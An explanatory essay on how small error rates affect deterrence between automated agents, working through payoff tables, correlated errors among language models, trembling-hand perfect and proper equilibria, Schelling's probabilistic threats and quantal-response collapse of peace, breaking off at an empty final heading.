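# Small error rates and the stability of deterrence between automated agents

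## Deterrence between machines and the ways it can go wrong by mistake

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more from retaliation than it would gain by attacking. Most of the theory dates from the decades after 1945. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* traces it to the strategist Bernard Brodie, who realised shortly after Hiroshima and Nagasaki that preventing war would become the main goal of American security policy. Later writers recast it in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players in their models were governments, but the mathematics does not require that. Software now makes some decisions with the same structure. Here, an automated agent means software that chooses or carries out actions without a person approving each one, which could be anything from a trading algorithm to a language model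 with tools.

Automated agents sometimes act by mistake or respond to an attack that never happened. The error rate that deterrence can withstand depends on what the two sides stand to lose and what kinds of mistakes they make.

### Two agents, four outcomes

In a hypothetical standoff, two hostile states have each hidden malicious code in the other's power grid. An automated agent on each side, A and B, decides whether to trigger it. At a given moment, each agent either holds or strikes without knowing what the other is doing. A strike blacks out part of the other country and damages the servers it would use to strike back, so any retaliation is weaker.

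The standoff game reduces this to four outcomes. In each cell A's payoff comes first, then B's.

| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −L, −c |
| A strikes | −c, −L | −L+d, −L+d |

If both hold, each gets 0. An agent that strikes while the other holds gets −c, where c is the retaliation it should expect minus the gain from the attack. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 10 to A's side, B's surviving code could do 80 of damage in return, and the chance that B's side would use it is three in four. The expected retaliation is then 60, and c is 50. An agent that holds while the other strikes suffers the full damage, L, say 100. If both strike, each partly blunts the other's attack and suffers 80 instead of 100. The difference, d, is 20, which is the damage an agent avoids by striking too.

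A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual holding is an equilibrium as long as c is positive, because an agent that switches to striking lowers its payoff from 0 to −50, and this loss is what deters it. Mutual striking is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to holding while the other strikes lowers its payoff from −80 to −100. The same two agents, with the same payoffs, can therefore be at peace, which both prefer, or in a war that neither gains by being the only one to stop. They stay at peace because each thinks the other is unlikely enough to strike. The highest probability of a strike that still allows this, called the tolerated error rate, depends on how c compares with d.

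The game has a long history. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up at war because each feared the other's fear. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) illustrates the problem with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, yet each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, drew up a similar table for the United States and the Soviet Union, with "Wait" and "Strike" as the options. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) give a modern version in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. They set the payoff from peace at 1 and from mutual conflict at 0, call the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent the first-strike advantage g, and call the loss from being peaceful under attack the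 second-strike disadvantage l. In the standoff game, c is 1−g and d is l.

Both numbers depend heavily on hardware. Schelling held that a balance is stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. Ellsberg applied this to particular weapons. Missiles in submarines or hardened silos survive a first strike, so attacking them gains little, and d shrinks while c grows. Exposed missiles at fixed sites in Europe would have the opposite effect, because they add to what their owner can do by striking first and so make waiting more dangerous for the opponent. For the two grid agents, the equivalent of a submarine would be attack code copied to so many places that no first strike could disable it.

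Much of the classical literature used the game of Chicken instead, in which mutual conflict is the worst outcome for both players. In the notation above, c and d are both negative in Chicken, so an agent gains by attacking a passive opponent and does better to give way when attacked. Zagare objects that mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in Chicken either, so the model cannot explain a lasting peace between rational players. The model also leaves accident or miscalculation as the only route to war. The standoff game is the better starting point for studying mistakes because it begins with a peace that would hold without them.

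The model leaves out a good deal. It counts expected retaliation after a lone strike as part of c instead of making it a move in the game, so it assumes that the threat is credible. The agents meet only once. Each also knows that the other prefers peace, so the model omits what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call mistrust, the worry that the opponent may be a type that attacks whatever happens. Real rivals have that worry, but leaving it out means that any trouble in the model must come from error.

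### Three kinds of error

An execution error, which game theorists call a tremble, happens when an agent does something other than what it chose. For example, agent A selects "hold", but a bug in a scheduling script sends the strike command.

A perception error happens when an agent acts on a wrong signal, whether a false alarm, a missed attack or a wrongly identified attacker. For example, agent A might mistake a burnt-out transformer for an attack by agent B and retaliate. Misidentifying the attacker requires at least three parties. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) model this case in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, any of several attackers may strike a defender, who sees only an unreliable signal of which one did it and wants to retaliate only against the guilty one.

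Decision noise means that an agent has some probability of picking a worse option, and that probability usually falls as the option gets worse. A language-model agent that rates holding well above striking will still strike occasionally if it draws its answer at random with odds based on those ratings.

The literature does not always follow these three definitions. Schelling gave each player one fixed probability of attacking when it should not, and deliberately did not specify whether the cause was irrationality, misjudged payoffs or a force sent by mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky define misperception as imperfect observation of an opponent's actions, yet one of their examples is a junior commander who acts more aggressively than the leaders wanted. For the leaders, that is an execution error. The other side observes the act correctly and is wrong only about who intended it. Horowitz, Scharre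 and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, separate accidental escalation, where a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, where it acts as intended but does not know that the act crosses the opponent's red line. Accidental escalation is an execution error. Inadvertent escalation fits none of the three definitions neatly, since the agent's choice, action and sensors may all be sound and only its understanding of the other side is wrong.

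The distinctions matter because the errors respond differently to the stakes. A bug that sends the wrong command may be just as likely when the command is catastrophic as when it is trivial. Decision noise, as defined, falls as the stakes rise. Ellsberg argued in 1960 that governments' errors follow this second pattern, because decision-makers take more care to avoid accidents, false alarms and unauthorised acts when a strike looks worse compared with waiting. That is plausible for an organisation that can spend money on locks and procedures. Whether it holds for software is an empirical question, and much of the theory of mistakes depends on the answer.

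### Errors that arrive together

Suppose agents A and B each strike by mistake on one day in a hundred. If their errors are independent, then over 10,000 days at least one of them strikes on about 199 days, and both strike on the same day about once. If they instead run the same faulty software on the same data and always err together, mistaken strikes occur on only about 100 days, but both sides strike on each of those days. Each agent's error rate is 1 percent in both cases, so an observer cannot distinguish them from that rate alone.

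Whether errors are independent matters even more for safeguards. Requiring a second agent to confirm every strike cuts the rate of mistaken strikes from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand if the two agents' errors are independent, but has no effect if their errors always coincide.

Correlated errors are mistakes that several agents tend to make together, for example because they run the same model or read the same faulty data. They are common among language models. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another and a program checked both against fixed rules. When the two agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90 percent of the missions on which either failed. Two independent agents that each failed 38 percent of the time, about that model's rate elsewhere in the experiment, would both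 fail on only about 23 percent of such missions. Part of the overlap probably comes from the handoff itself, since the second agent works on whatever the first one passes along. But in a separate arrangement with three workers, a pair running the same model still shared 83 to 85 percent of their failures. Pairing different models reduced the association, but taking them from different companies made no reliable further difference.

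Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. It found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while random guessing would produce a match one third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions.

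Some of this agreement may be due more to the questions than to the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will look correlated if both succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones, even if nothing else connects them. This objection is weaker for deterrence than elsewhere. If a solar storm garbles both sides' sensors and both agents strike, it hardly matters whether they shared a flaw or received an input that would have fooled anyone. The cause does matter for the remedy, because buying a different model helps only where the agents fail together because of their models. Even then the gain may be modest. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models for how differently they produce text. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers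 than equally capable groups.

### Real systems that resemble the game

No known pair of machines plays the standoff game exactly. Several systems share parts of it.

A missile-warning system with pre-delegated launch, meaning that leaders have authorised retaliation in advance if certain conditions occur, would be closest to the model in stakes. Horowitz and colleagues expect the temptation to automate to be strongest for states that fear losing their ability to retaliate. They add that a state might automate its launch procedures, or merely threaten to, in order to gain leverage over opponents. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines the possibility that artificial intelligence could make nuclear threats more effective. Present practice is some way from the model. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), existing early-warning systems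 use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. This corresponds to the model's perception stage, but people still make the launch decision, and they have had to deal with false alarms. The gap between practice and the model may narrow, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is entering nuclear systems ahead of the safety frameworks needed to manage it.

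In at least some modes, automated air defence can detect a target and fire on it without a human decision. But its errors usually affect an aircraft or a missile rather than another agent that is weighing whether to strike, and any retaliation comes later, from people.

Trading and pricing algorithms face one another without a person approving each move, and they produce excellent data. A pricing algorithm can "strike" by undercutting a rival and "retaliate" with a price war. Undercutting is usually profitable in a single round, which makes c negative, so only the prospect of future rounds can deter it. Trading algorithms mostly do not threaten each other, but they resemble the standoff in their speed and feedback. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, likens possible chain reactions between autonomous weapons to flash crashes in financial markets, though a flash crash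 costs only money.

Language-model agents most closely resemble the agents in the deterrence model in their errors. They can misread a situation, issue a command that does something other than what they selected, and choose at random among options by design. Their payoffs fit the model least well, because nobody writes c and d into such an agent. An experimenter can state these values in a prompt, but still has to infer from the agent's behaviour which payoffs it acts on. The agent also has far more possible actions than hold or strike.

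### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what follows from a given assumption about errors and which changes to that assumption would reverse the conclusion, but it cannot supply the error rates. Ellsberg wrote of his own table that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions", though he also complained that officials who dismissed such frameworks as too simple then relied on cruder, unwritten ones.

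Experiments let a researcher observe behaviour under known conditions by fixing c and d, injecting false alarms at a chosen rate and counting the strikes. The players can be people or software. The drawback is a loss of realism, since the stakes are small or imaginary and a language model tested one year may be out of use the next.

Incident records come from systems that handle real weapons or money, and they often include the cause of the error. They rarely include how many times the same system worked without trouble, which is needed to compute an error rate. There are no cases to count for the outcome that matters most, accidental war. Horowitz and colleagues knew of none in 2019, and no accidental nuclear war has happened since. Two nuclear powers have faced each other since 1949. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war was the same every year and independent from year to year, 77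 years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a chance of just under 4 percent a year.

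## Errors that shrink to zero: trembling-hand perfect and proper equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. A small game in van Damme's (2002) survey *Strategic equilibrium* translates directly into deterrence. An attacker moves first. If it refrains, it gets 1 and the defender gets 3. If it attacks, the defender can either give in, so that the attacker gets 3 and the defender gets 1, or retaliate, so that both get 0.

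Suppose the attacker refrains and the defender plans to retaliate. Neither gains by changing only its own strategy. Attacking would lower the attacker's payoff from 1 to 0, and the defender's plan doesn't reduce its own payoff because no attack triggers it. But if an attack did come, the defender would do better to give in and keep a payoff of 1, so an attacker that works this out will attack.

The German economist Reinhard Selten first dealt with such threats in 1965. He required the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that is a complete game on its own, a condition now called subgame perfection. This rules out the empty threat above, because the defender's reply to an attack is itself a small game. It has no effect on games like the standoff, where the two sides move without seeing each other's choices and there is no smaller game to check. In *Reexamination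 of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) therefore proposed a stricter test and conceded that his earlier use of "perfect" had been premature. The new test assumes that every player sometimes makes mistakes.

### Selten's trembling hand

The definition adds errors to a game and then makes them vanish. It has four steps, given here in van Damme's version:

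1. Whenever a player has to act, there is a small probability ε of a lapse that Selten called "momentary insanity". This probability does not depend on what the player intended, and all lapses are independent of one another.
2. During a lapse, some unspecified mechanism picks the action, giving each available action a positive probability σ. A player who intends an action with probability s therefore takes it with probability (1−ε)s + εσ. However careful the player is, that probability never falls below εσ, the action's minimum error probability.
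3. The original game with these lapses added is the perturbed game. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intended strategy is the best available, given that everyone may lapse.
4. Now let ε shrink towards zero. If the equilibria of the perturbed games approach some set of strategies, that set is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game.

In the attack game, lapses cause an attack with probability e even when the attacker intends to refrain. Planning to retaliate then lowers the defender's expected payoff by e, because retaliating gives it 0 instead of the 1 it gets from giving in. However small e is, the defender does better by planning to give in, and the attacker, expecting this, attacks, so the peaceful equilibrium is not trembling-hand perfect.

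The test is lenient in that an equilibrium passes if a single pattern of shrinking errors supports it, even if many other patterns would not. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided players never forget what they knew or did.

The standoff game assumes that retaliation is credible. If the other side would choose not to retaliate, c in the grid example would be −10 instead of 50, and there would be no peace even without errors.

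### The tolerated error rate

Suppose agent A thinks that B will strike with probability q. If A holds, its expected payoff is −qL. If A strikes, its expected payoff is

−(1−q)c + q(−L+d).

The term −qL appears in both and cancels. Holding is therefore at least as good as striking when

(1−q)c ≥ qd, or q ≤ c/(c+d).

This threshold is the tolerated error rate. The left side of the first inequality is what A loses by striking an agent that would have held, and the right side is what A saves by striking an agent that would have struck anyway. Of the total damage of being struck, L, only the part that A can avoid by striking matters, because A suffers the rest whatever it does.

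| c | d | Tolerated error rate | Is mutual holding perfect? | Is mutual striking perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 71% | yes | yes |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | yes | yes |
| 2 | 80 | 2.4% | yes | yes |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | yes | no |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | no | yes |

When d is 0, an agent under attack gains nothing by striking too. Mutual striking is still a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that is certain the other will strike gets −L either way. But if there is any chance that the other agent will hold by mistake, holding is better, because striking an agent that holds loses c. Mutual striking is therefore not trembling-hand perfect. This is the extreme case in which a first strike cannot damage the other side's forces, so the fear of being struck first gives neither agent a reason to attack.

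When c is 0, the expected loss from retaliation equals the gain from a surprise attack. Mutual holding is a Nash equilibrium, but only because each side is indifferent between holding and striking. Any chance that the other side will strike by mistake makes striking the better choice, so mutual holding is not trembling-hand perfect.

If c and d are both positive, peace and war both pass Selten's test, so it does not help choose between them. When errors are rarer than both c/(c+d) and d/(c+d), an agent does best to hold if it expects the other to hold and to strike if it expects a strike. With two players, as van Damme explains, the test excludes only equilibria that use a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. In the standoff game with neither c nor d negative, a strategy is weakly dominated only when c or d is exactly zero.

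The test also fails to distinguish a sturdy peace from a fragile one. Suppose each agent strikes by mistake 3 percent of the time. With c = 20 and d = 10, holding beats striking by 20 × 0.97 − 10 × 0.03, or 19.1. With c = 2 and d = 80, striking beats holding by 80 × 0.03 − 2 × 0.97, or 0.46, so the same error rate ends the peace. Both peaces are still perfect equilibria, because the definition considers error rates that approach zero, and these eventually fall below c/(c+d), the threshold under which holding is better. That threshold is 67 percent in the first standoff and 2.4 percent in the second. Real machines' error rates stop somewhere above zero, so for them c/(c+d) is much more useful than knowing whether an equilibrium is perfect.

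### Whose errors, and whether they coincide

Selten assumes that lapses are independent, but software faults often are not, and this changes the result in the standoff game. An agent's intention matters only when the agent is working properly. If A and B each lapse 3 percent of the time independently, then whenever A is working properly there is a 3 percent chance that B is striking by mistake. If they always lapse together, that chance is zero. With c = 2 and d = 80, A would strike first if errors were independent, but would do better to hold if they were fully shared and A knew it. Shared errors would still cause a two-sided war 3 percent of the time, but they would not give either agent a reason to start one.

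With three agents, a precaution can be worthwhile when errors are correlated but not when they are independent. Suppose A can disperse its forces. Dispersal gains 10 if neighbours B and C both strike, loses 1 if only one of them does, and makes no difference if both hold. Each neighbour strikes by mistake 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, exactly one neighbour strikes in 1.98 percent of cases and both strike in 0.01 percent, so dispersal loses about 0.02 on average. If the errors always coincide, it gains 0.1. Dispersal fails Selten's definition because independent double errors become negligible compared with single ones as the error rate shrinks. But it is not weakly dominated, because it helps when both neighbours strike. Van Damme gives the general result that, with more than two players, a strategy that is not weakly dominated may be a best reply only to opponents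 whose errors are correlated.

Game theorists have also disagreed about whether players should allow for their own future mistakes. Suppose an operator can disarm a weapon today or leave it armed and disarm it tomorrow, with the same benefit if all goes well. Under Selten's definition, the operator allows for their own possible lapse tomorrow and so disarms today. Under van Damme's variant, quasi-perfect equilibrium, the operator allows only for other players' lapses and so may wait. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, found this odd, since a player has no reason to risk a mistake they could avoid without losing anything. In their own version, players allow for their future lapses but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' lapses. These differences don't affect the standoff game, where each agent moves once, but they would matter to a government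 deciding how long to leave an automated agent in charge of a weapon. A government that thinks its own software is infinitely more reliable than its rival's would probably be wrong.

### Myerson's proper equilibrium

Selten's definition allows a disastrous mistake to be as likely as a trivial one, or even more likely. In *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, the economist Roger Myerson (1978) proposed a test in which worse mistakes are far less likely than milder ones.

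Proper equilibrium is defined using strategies that give every action a positive probability. For a small number ε, these strategies are ε-proper if, whenever one action is worse for a player than another, the player takes the worse action with at most ε times the probability of the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper strategies as ε goes to zero. If a player has a best action, a second-best and a worst, the second-best has a probability of at most ε and the worst at most ε². If ε is one in a thousand, the player takes the worst action with a probability of at most one in a million.

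In the standoff game each agent has only two actions, hold and strike, so its only possible mistake is to take the one it didn't intend. Since an agent has no other mistakes to rank by how much they lower its payoff, every perfect equilibrium is also proper.

Trembling-hand perfect and proper equilibrium can differ when there are three actions. *Computational Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Dán (2025), presents Myerson's example of this. The actions in it are abstract, but for deterrence one can read them as standing down, going on high alert and launching. In each cell of the payoff matrix, the two agents receive equal payoffs.

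| | Other stands down | Other on high alert | Other launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand down | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| High alert | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Launch | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Mutual standing down, mutual high alert and mutual launch are all Nash equilibria. Mutual launch is not trembling-hand perfect, because high alert is never worse than launching and is better if there is any chance the other agent will not launch.

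Mutual high alert is perfect. Suppose the other agent is on high alert but stands down by mistake with probability ε and launches by mistake with the same probability. The three actions then earn:

- **Stand down:** ε − 9ε = −8ε
- **High alert:** −7ε
- **Launch:** −9ε − 7(1−2ε) − 7ε = −7 − 2ε

High alert is best for any small ε. An agent that stood down would gain 1 if the other happened to do the same, but would lose 2 more than an alert agent if the other launched. Two agents can therefore stay on alert indefinitely to guard against each other's accidental launch, though both would prefer that they both stand down.

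That result depends on the two mistakes being about equally likely. If the other agent stands down by mistake with probability s and launches by mistake with probability m, standing down beats high alert whenever s is more than twice m. Myerson's condition guarantees this, because launching against an alert opponent lowers an agent's payoff by about 7 and standing down barely lowers it, so accidental launches must be far rarer than accidental stand-downs. Each agent then does better to stand down on purpose, which leaves mutual standing down as the only proper equilibrium.

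Adding a bad option can make an equilibrium perfect. Without the launch option, mutual high alert would not be perfect, because standing down would never be worse than high alert and would sometimes be better. Adding launch makes mutual high alert perfect because an agent might launch by accident, even though no sensible agent would choose to. Myerson's condition removes this effect by making the accident too rare to matter.

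### Are costlier machine faults rarer?

The usual argument for Myerson's condition, as van Damme presents it, is that players put more effort into preventing worse mistakes. Kleppe, Borm and Hendrickx objected in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium* (2012) that the concept's original thought experiment did not justify making severe mistakes so much rarer than harmless ones, and they supplied a justification based on the players' own strategic choices. Harsanyi and Selten's uniformly perfect equilibrium (1988) instead treats all mistakes as equally likely, and under that assumption mutual high alert survives as an equilibrium.

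With an automated agent, people usually do the work of preventing costly errors in advance. Engineers may require two separate confirmations for a launch command and none for a stand-down command, which makes launch faults rarer. But this protects only against failures they anticipated. The chance of a corrupted memory cell or a mislabelled command doesn't depend on the cost of the outcome, and some past nuclear false alarms came from faults that were likewise unrelated to their cost.

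Worse mistakes may well be rarer, then, but Myerson's condition is much stronger, because it makes the worse mistake rarer by a factor that grows without limit. The factor needed to rule out mutual high alert depends on the payoffs. In the example, accidental launches need only be less than half as common as accidental stand-downs, which a modest safeguard might achieve. If an agent that stood down lost 1,007 to a launch instead of 9, accidental launches would have to be more than a thousand times rarer than accidental stand-downs. Mutual high alert fails Myerson's test in both cases, but with real machines it might well persist in the second.

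Both concepts also treat an unexpected move as a mistake, even though it may be deliberate. Van Damme describes a game in which A can accept a settlement worth 2 or enter a contest with B. In the contest, each side either presses or yields. If only one presses, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get 0. In one proper equilibrium, A settles because it expects B to press. If A enters anyway, B treats this as a slip, assumes that A will yield, and presses. But an agent that has deliberately given up 2 would hardly yield for 1. Its entry makes sense only if it means to press for 3, in which case B should yield. A defender that treats every border incursion as a malfunction would make the same mistake as B, and an adversary could exploit it.

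### Retaliation by accident

A small chance of retaliation can deter an attack even when nobody would retaliate on purpose, and taking errors to zero also removes this effect. Schelling worked out how small that chance can be fifteen years before Selten's paper. Suppose an attacker gains 1 if its attack goes unpunished and loses X if the defender retaliates. If the probability of retaliation is r, the attacker's average payoff is (1−r) − rX, which is negative when r exceeds 1/(1+X). If X is 1,000, retaliation that happens only by mistake deters the attack if its probability exceeds 1 in 1,001.

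Selten's definition keeps the payoffs fixed while the error rate falls to zero, so the expected penalty (the error rate multiplied by the penalty X) also falls to zero. This does little harm in the attack game at the start of this section, where accidental retaliation would have to follow two attacks in three before it deterred anyone. But it is badly misleading for nuclear weapons, where the error rate may be tiny but the penalty is enormous. The two grid agents fall in between. An attack is worth 10 and retaliation does 80 of damage, so accidental retaliation would have to follow more than one attack in eight to deter an attack.

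Schelling called this kind of deterrent "the threat that leaves something to chance". The side making it says, in effect, "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." His main example was inadvertent war. Soviet pressure would put American forces on alert, which made them more likely to respond to a false alarm or an ambiguous incident. Soviet leaders might doubt that the United States would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, but still worry about setting off one that neither side had chosen. Because the threat does not depend on anyone's willingness to carry it out, the objection to empty threats does not apply.

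Schelling also showed why a small chance of retaliation can be better for the defender than a certainty. Suppose that 1 percent of attacks will happen regardless of the threat, perhaps because the attacker's own system malfunctions. The defender gains 1 from successful deterrence and loses 1,000 if it retaliates. If retaliation is certain, the defender gets 0.99 on average from deterrence but loses 10 from retaliating, for a total of about −9, and this total falls further as attacks by mistake become more common. If retaliation has a probability just above 1 in 1,001, the defender still deters every attack that it can and ends up with about 0.98.

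All this assumes that an attack makes the accident more likely. If the accident is just as likely when the opponent refrains, the opponent faces the same chance of losing 1,000 either way, and by attacking it also gains 1 whenever the accident does not happen. A system that launches at random endangers its neighbours but gives them no reason to refrain from attacking. Schelling compared such threats to a watchdog, which deters intruders because it is more likely to bite them than passers-by.

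In Schelling's calculation, the chance that the threat goes off despite compliance reduces its value to the defender but does not change the 1/(1+X) threshold for the attacker. That suits his example of a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun. Most of the danger comes before the hitchhiker can comply, and it ends soon after he does. An automated retaliation system that stays switched on is different, because an opponent that refrains goes on bearing the risk. If the chance of an accident without an attack is a fraction a of the chance after one, the attacker's threshold rises to 1/(1 + X(1−a)). With X at 1,000, this gives:

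| Accident risk without an attack, as a share of the risk after one | Risk after an attack needed to deter | Risk that remains without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,001 | none |
| 1/10 | 1 in 901 | 1 in 9,010 |
| 1/2 | 1 in 501 | 1 in 1,002 |
| 9/10 | 1 in 101 | about 1 in 112 |
| 1 | impossible | – |

If the defender also loses 1,000 in an accident and gains 1 from preventing the attack, the threat is worth having only while the share stays below about one half. Above that, the defender expects to lose more from peacetime accidents than it gains from deterrence. With these stakes, an automated system therefore has to be at least about twice as error-prone after an attack as in peacetime.

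Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (*International Organization*), built a fuller model of Schelling's idea. A defender first chooses how strongly to arm, which sets its chance p of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to try to seize an asset, and the defender decides whether to fight or give in. Once fighting starts, an accidental nuclear exchange can happen at a constant rate n, which Schram takes to be higher when launch decisions are decentralised or automated. The war ends conventionally at the rate α/(p(1−p)). This rate is lowest when the sides are evenly matched, so those wars last longest and allow the most time for an accident.

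Deterrence requires that war look bad enough to the challenger and that the defender be willing to fight. Suppose, for simplicity, that both sides value the asset at v, have a running cost of fighting k, and lose N in a nuclear exchange. The defender's chance of winning must then be at least αv/(k+nN) to deter the challenger, and at least 1 − αv/(k+nN) for the defender to be willing to fight. A higher accident rate n lowers the first threshold and raises the second.

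Suppose α is 1, k is 8 and N is 100. If the asset is worth 6 to each side, the challenger's condition is the harder one to meet. Raising n from 0 to 0.02 lowers the chance of winning that the defender needs for deterrence from 75 to 60 percent, so the accident risk partly substitutes for military strength. If the asset is worth 3, the defender's willingness to fight is the harder condition, and the same change raises the requirement from 62.5 to 70 percent. The challenger knows that the defender also fears an accident and may give in to avoid one.

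This explains why Schram finds that a higher accident rate always makes war less likely but does not always improve deterrence. Some wars are avoided because the challenger does not act, and others because the defender lets the challenger take the asset. A state that automated its launch decisions to look more dangerous could lose minor disputes it would previously have fought over.

The accident risk in Schram's model exists only once the two sides are fighting, which makes it as effective a deterrent as it could be. Schram excludes the Cuban Missile Crisis because its nuclear risk arose without a conventional war. The model also doesn't cover a launch system that can misfire in peacetime. Its peacetime faults would not punish anyone for attacking, and in a standoff they would count towards the strike probability that the other side has to tolerate, which can be no more than 2.4 percent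 when c = 2 and d = 80.

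## Errors that persist and feed on each other: quantal response and mutual fear

Real machines keep making errors at some rate above zero, and each side has to plan around the other's errors. The political scientist Richard McKelvey and the economist Thomas Palfrey introduced the standard model of this situation in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). Players in the model respond to payoffs with some noise and expect everyone else to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities in which each player responds noisily to the others' noisy behaviour.

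In the most common version, logit QRE, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff and λ is the player's precision. With two actions, a player takes the one that is worse by x with probability

1/(1 + exp(λx)).

When λ is 0, the player chooses each of its two actions with equal probability. When λ is 1, it chooses the worse action about 27 percent of the time if doing so lowers its payoff by 1, and about 0.7 percent of the time if doing so lowers its payoff by 5. As λ grows without limit, mistakes disappear and the equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

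*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) derives this formula by adding a random disturbance to the payoff of each action and having the player pick the action with the higher total. The disturbance may be a failure of reasoning or a real part of the player's payoffs that an outside observer cannot see.

In logit QRE, multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so errors become rarer as the stakes rise. That may not be true of software. A language model that draws its next word at random uses the same formula, but with its internal scores in place of payoffs, and those scores need not reflect how bad a mistake would be.

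### How a small error rate can end a peace

If agent B strikes with probability p, agent A does better by holding than by striking, by an average of c − (c+d)p. Agent A therefore strikes with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ[c − (c+d)p])). If both agents have the same payoffs and precision, a symmetric equilibrium is a value of p that satisfies

p = 1/(1 + exp(λ[c − (c+d)p])).

Because p appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically. With c = 2 and d = 8, the tolerated error rate is 20 percent.

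| Precision λ | Strike rate against an agent certain to hold | Strike rate in the peaceful equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.27% |
| 2.2 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 1.95 | 2.0% | none exists |

At high precision, the two columns are almost equal. At λ = 2, each agent strikes about twice as often as it would against an agent that never erred. The peaceful equilibrium disappears when λ falls below about 1.96. Just above that threshold, each agent strikes 5.4 percent of the time. Below it, in the only remaining equilibrium, both agents strike almost every time, at a rate above 99.99 percent when λ is 1.95.

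The collapse comes far below the tolerated rate of 20 percent because each side's errors reduce the other's loss from striking by mistake, and agents make mistakes more often when they lose less by them. Suppose λ is 1.9 and each agent at first expects the other always to hold. A strike then lowers the striker's expected payoff by 2, and each agent strikes 2.2 percent of the time. Once each accounts for the other's 2.2 percent, the loss falls to about 1.8 and the rate rises to 3.3 percent. The rate climbs slowly to 8 percent in the tenth round of adjustment and 17 percent in the thirteenth, then jumps to 38 and 97 percent in the next two. At λ = 2, the rate stops rising at 3.7 percent.

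The equation also has a second solution below 20 percent, which acts as a tipping point. At λ = 3 it lies at 13.9 percent. If both agents expected a strike rate above that, their responses would push the rate towards 100 percent, and if they expected a lower one, it would fall back to 0.27 percent. At λ = 2 the tipping point is 7.3 percent. As λ falls further, the tipping point and the peaceful equilibrium meet at 5.4 percent and vanish.

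Two comparisons show how much of the damage comes from the feedback. If a bug made each agent strike 5.4 percent of the time whatever the stakes, holding would still be better than striking by about 1.5, so a properly working agent would hold. If only one agent were noisy and the other always chose its best action, peace would last until λ fell to about 0.69, when the noisy agent would be striking 20 percent of the time.

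The feedback also depends on each agent knowing that the other makes errors. At λ = 1.9, two agents that each assumed the other made none would stay at an error rate of 2.2 percent. More accurate information about each other's errors would cause that rate to start rising.

The collapse point depends on how dangerous it is to wait. With c fixed at 2, it moves as follows.

| d | Tolerated error rate | Precision below which peace disappears | Strike rate just before it does |
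|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | none | – |
| 3 | 40% | 1.38 | 17.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 1.96 | 5.4% |
| 18 | 10% | 2.43 | 2.1% |
| 80 | 2.4% | 3.30 | 0.37% |

As d grows, the agents need more precision to stay at peace, and peace collapses at a smaller fraction of the tolerated error rate. At d = 3, peace lasts until errors reach almost half the tolerated rate, but at d = 80 it lasts only until they reach about a seventh. A designer who used the tolerated rate as a safety limit would therefore overestimate the safe error rate by the largest factor in the most dangerous standoffs.

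When c is larger than d, the strike rate rises smoothly towards 50 percent as λ falls to 0, with no sudden collapse. This is because holding is still better than striking against an opponent that chooses at random with equal odds, since it gains c when the opponent holds and loses d when the opponent strikes. This also illustrates McKelvey and Palfrey's finding that their model selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game. As λ gradually rises from 0, the equilibrium that starts with random choice leads to peace when c exceeds d and to war when d exceeds c.

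### When fear feeds on itself and when it does not

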